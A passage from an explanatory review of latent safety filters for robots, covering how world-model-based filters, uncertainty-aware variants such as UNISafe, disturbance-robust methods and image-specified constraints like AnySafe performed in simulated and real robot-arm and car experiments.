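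The threshold should be zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors and delays. A higher threshold also gives an earlier warning. If the classifier outputs exactly 1 for safe states and −1 for failures, a state from which failure is unavoidable in $k$ steps has the value $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of zero detects such a state up to 68 steps before the failure, and a threshold of 0.3 detects it up to 104 steps before.

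With a latent safety filter, the annotator only has to recognise a spill, and the filter uses the world model to work out when the spill became unavoidable. A supervisor with a stop button has to make both judgments themselves.

### Tests on a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and must avoid a round obstacle by steering alone. The world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering, and the simulator labelled the images. Since the true dynamics were known, Nakamura and colleagues could compute the exact unsafe set on a grid and compare it with two learned filters, one using images and the other using the car's true position and dynamics.

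The image filter had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.984, against 0.987 for the other filter. It classified about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the other filter. From 250 starting states where a collision was still avoidable, its safety policy kept the car safe in 240 and the other filter's policy in 246. For a simple system with plentiful data, learning from images reduced accuracy only slightly.

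In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a limit on distance would not have worked. In one recorded run, the filter predicted at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, and they had fallen by step 28.

The arm's own policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled one in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm finished the task in all the remaining runs. With only 50 runs, part of this difference could be chance. Nakamura and colleagues also tried a risk critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues proposed, trained in the same world model. With a threshold of 0.1, violations occurred in 28% of runs and another 4% were unfinished. Halving the threshold reduced violations only to 22% and raised unfinished runs to 70%.

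The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The team recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 in which a person spilled sweets while picking it up. They labelled the failures by hand.

The team deliberately trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter cut this to 4 runs, and in three of them only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

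The same filter worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and contain sweets of different weights. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder, which other researchers had pre-trained on a large collection of images, represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, but that the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

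They state that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour. Spilling sweets 150 times to collect such data does little harm, but hitting pedestrians to collect it would be unacceptable. The filter also has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value estimate can all be wrong.

Another limitation is that the filter intervenes at the last moment and replaces the whole action, which can disrupt the task. A barrier function would correct actions more gently, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) shows that the values learned by current latent methods are unsuitable for this. One reason is that training uses only the safety policy's actions, so the value estimates are inaccurate for the task policy's actions, which a barrier function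 has to correct.

### Safe predictions without data

A world model learns to produce latent states like those in its training recordings. It tends to do so even when given an action whose consequences the recordings don't show. When most of the recordings are safe, the state it produces usually looks safe too.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data contained no run in which the car entered one of them. When the model predicted such a run, the predicted car jumped out of the forbidden region to a safe place.

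The safety equation makes this error worse because it uses the best available action. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions, and the model correctly predicts that nine will end in failure. If the model has no data on the tenth and wrongly predicts a safe outcome, the filter treats the state as safe, and the safety policy chooses the tenth action.

Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a car that only drove straight or turned left, the filter marked states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to avoid the obstacle.

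### Treating uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, treats predictions with high epistemic uncertainty as failures. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the next latent state, and disagreement among them gives an uncertainty $u$ for each combination of state and action. The method then replaces the margin with

$$\min\{\,\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\,\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. If the classifier gives a predicted state a safe score of 0.9 but $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative and the state counts as a failure. The rest of the method is unchanged. The idea resembles Dyna-SAuR's certain set, but UNISafe applies it to camera images.

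The uncertainty estimate has to depend on the action as well as the predicted state, because a false prediction can look normal. In one test, the training data contained only safe runs, and the car had to avoid a region it had never entered. UNISafe detected 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar. When the team raised the threshold by 0.3, UNISafe detected only 43%.

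A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The team trained the filters on 3,000 recorded runs and tested them from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs, with everything unfamiliar treated as failure | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
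| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe variant that also counts random variation as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter trained only on successful runs failed about as often as the earlier filter, which had failures in its data. Its advantage of two percentage points is within the range of chance, and it left far more runs unfinished. The similar failure rates suggest that unfamiliarity can partly replace recorded accidents as a sign of risk. UNISafe used both kinds of information and had clearly fewer failures than either filter, but it overrode more than a third of the policy's actions and still failed in one run out of five.

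The team also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it collapse. The training data had 720 runs, including 90 failures. When the arm replayed 50 action sequences that had previously brought the tower down, it failed less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

UNISafe sets its uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar. The guarantee does not cover how often the filter misses an unfamiliar and dangerous transition, because the calibration data by definition contains no examples of these.

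Seo and colleagues say they guarantee only this component, not the safety of the whole filter. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction occurs while it runs. Even then, they warn, a prediction may be wrong in a familiar situation.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate that last problem in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that travels 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs without this zone. All the networks in the ensemble had learned the same normal speed, so their disagreement stayed low in the zone, and UNISafe failed to prevent a collision.

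The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter's threshold when the learned value is inconsistent with the value that the safety equation implies one step later. Cao and Bansal point out that both values come from the same world model, so they can agree even when the model is wrong.

At each step, their own method measures the model's prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value of $V$ it can find in that region. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose, the region grew, and the safety policy steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

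The filter starts with the largest permitted radius, so it is most cautious before it has observed any errors. But the region grows only after the car starts slipping, which may be too late if an obstacle is just inside the zone. The theorem limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius, not the number of collisions. It also assumes that the new run is statistically similar to the runs used to set the largest radius, which may not hold in a zone that those runs did not include.

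### Outcomes that depend on chance

Even a world model trained on ample data may be unable to predict which of several outcomes an action will have. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) considers a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may succeed or flip the egg over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the cameras don't show.

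The original latent filter averages over such outcomes. If success (value 0.8) and a flipped egg (value −0.4) are equally likely, the average is 0.2, so a filter with a threshold of zero would permit an action that fails half the time.

Seo and Bajcsy instead train a second network to find the worst plausible outcome. Its predictions may differ from the world model's only by a limited amount and must resemble recorded states. Without these limits, the network could predict impossible outcomes, such as a car swerving while its wheels point straight ahead, and the filter would forbid safe actions.

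They tested this on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed left and right at random. The car failed in 11.4% of runs with the averaging filter and 3.8% with theirs. When random drift disturbed the car's position, the failure rate fell from 21.8% to 2.1%. A simpler filter, which used the worst of ten random predictions, had a failure rate of 3.4%, but it marked 16% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 2% for theirs. On a real arm, the method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

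This method addresses a different problem from UNISafe. It protects against unlucky outcomes like those in the training data and, by design, excludes outcomes unlike any in the data. A robot that faces both unknown hazards and hidden oil would need both kinds of protection.

### Information that the encoder discards

The encoder can also cause errors before any prediction is made. As with other compressed states, a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same encoding, and no filter that relies on the encoder can then distinguish them.

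Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much caution this forces on a filter. They group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazardous ones, the overlap is

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. Suppose one cell has 60 safe transitions and no hazards, another has 30 safe ones and 2 hazards, and a third has 10 safe ones and 40 hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard has to refuse 40 of the 100 safe transitions.

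Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated navigation task: training a classifier on an existing world model, including the labels in the world model's training, and training a separate encoder only to recognise danger. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discarded, but it cannot recover information missing from the camera images, such as the oil on the spatula.

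They also use conformal prediction to limit missed hazards, which UNISafe's guarantee does not do. To keep the chance of accepting a hazardous action at or below 1%, the engineer needs at least 99 recorded hazards that were not used in training, and future hazards must be statistically similar to them. The robot also needs a backup policy that keeps it safe whenever the filter rejects an action.

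### Constraints given as images

The filters described so far all have a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user change that definition while the robot is in use by supplying an image of what must not happen. For example, if the robot sweeps a table, the user could show it a picture of chocolates in the corner where they should not go.

A network called a projector converts the latent states of the current image and the user's image into vectors $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z_c$. The current state counts as a failure if their similarity reaches a threshold,

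$$\text{sim}(\tilde z,\tilde z_c)\ge\theta,$$

where the similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The engineers set $\theta$ with pairs of images that people would consider similar. During training, the method picks random recorded images and treats each as a possible constraint, so it does not have to solve the safety equation again for each new request.

In the car simulation, AnySafe kept the car safe from 92.4% of starting states, about the same as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle (90.8%). When the team compared the world model's latent states directly, without the projector, the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states fell from 94% to 76%.

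In 30 test runs on a real robot arm that swept chocolates with a brush, AnySafe kept the chocolates far enough from the forbidden place about 98% of the time. It also recognised a forbidden place that lay between two other regions. The team had trained separate filters for those two regions, and these filters did not respond to the place between them.

Agrawal and colleagues note that AnySafe can adapt only to images like those in the world model's training data, and that the projector needs detailed labels. In the sweeping task, these labels measured how close the objects' positions were in two images, so the engineers had already chosen position as the feature to compare. If a user shows such a robot a picture of a cup beside a laptop, it will avoid putting the cup in that spot even after someone has moved the laptop. A sentence such as "keep the cup away from the laptop" could express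 the intended rule more directly, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works toward filters that accept constraints in language. The latent state would still have to include the positions of both the cup and the laptop.
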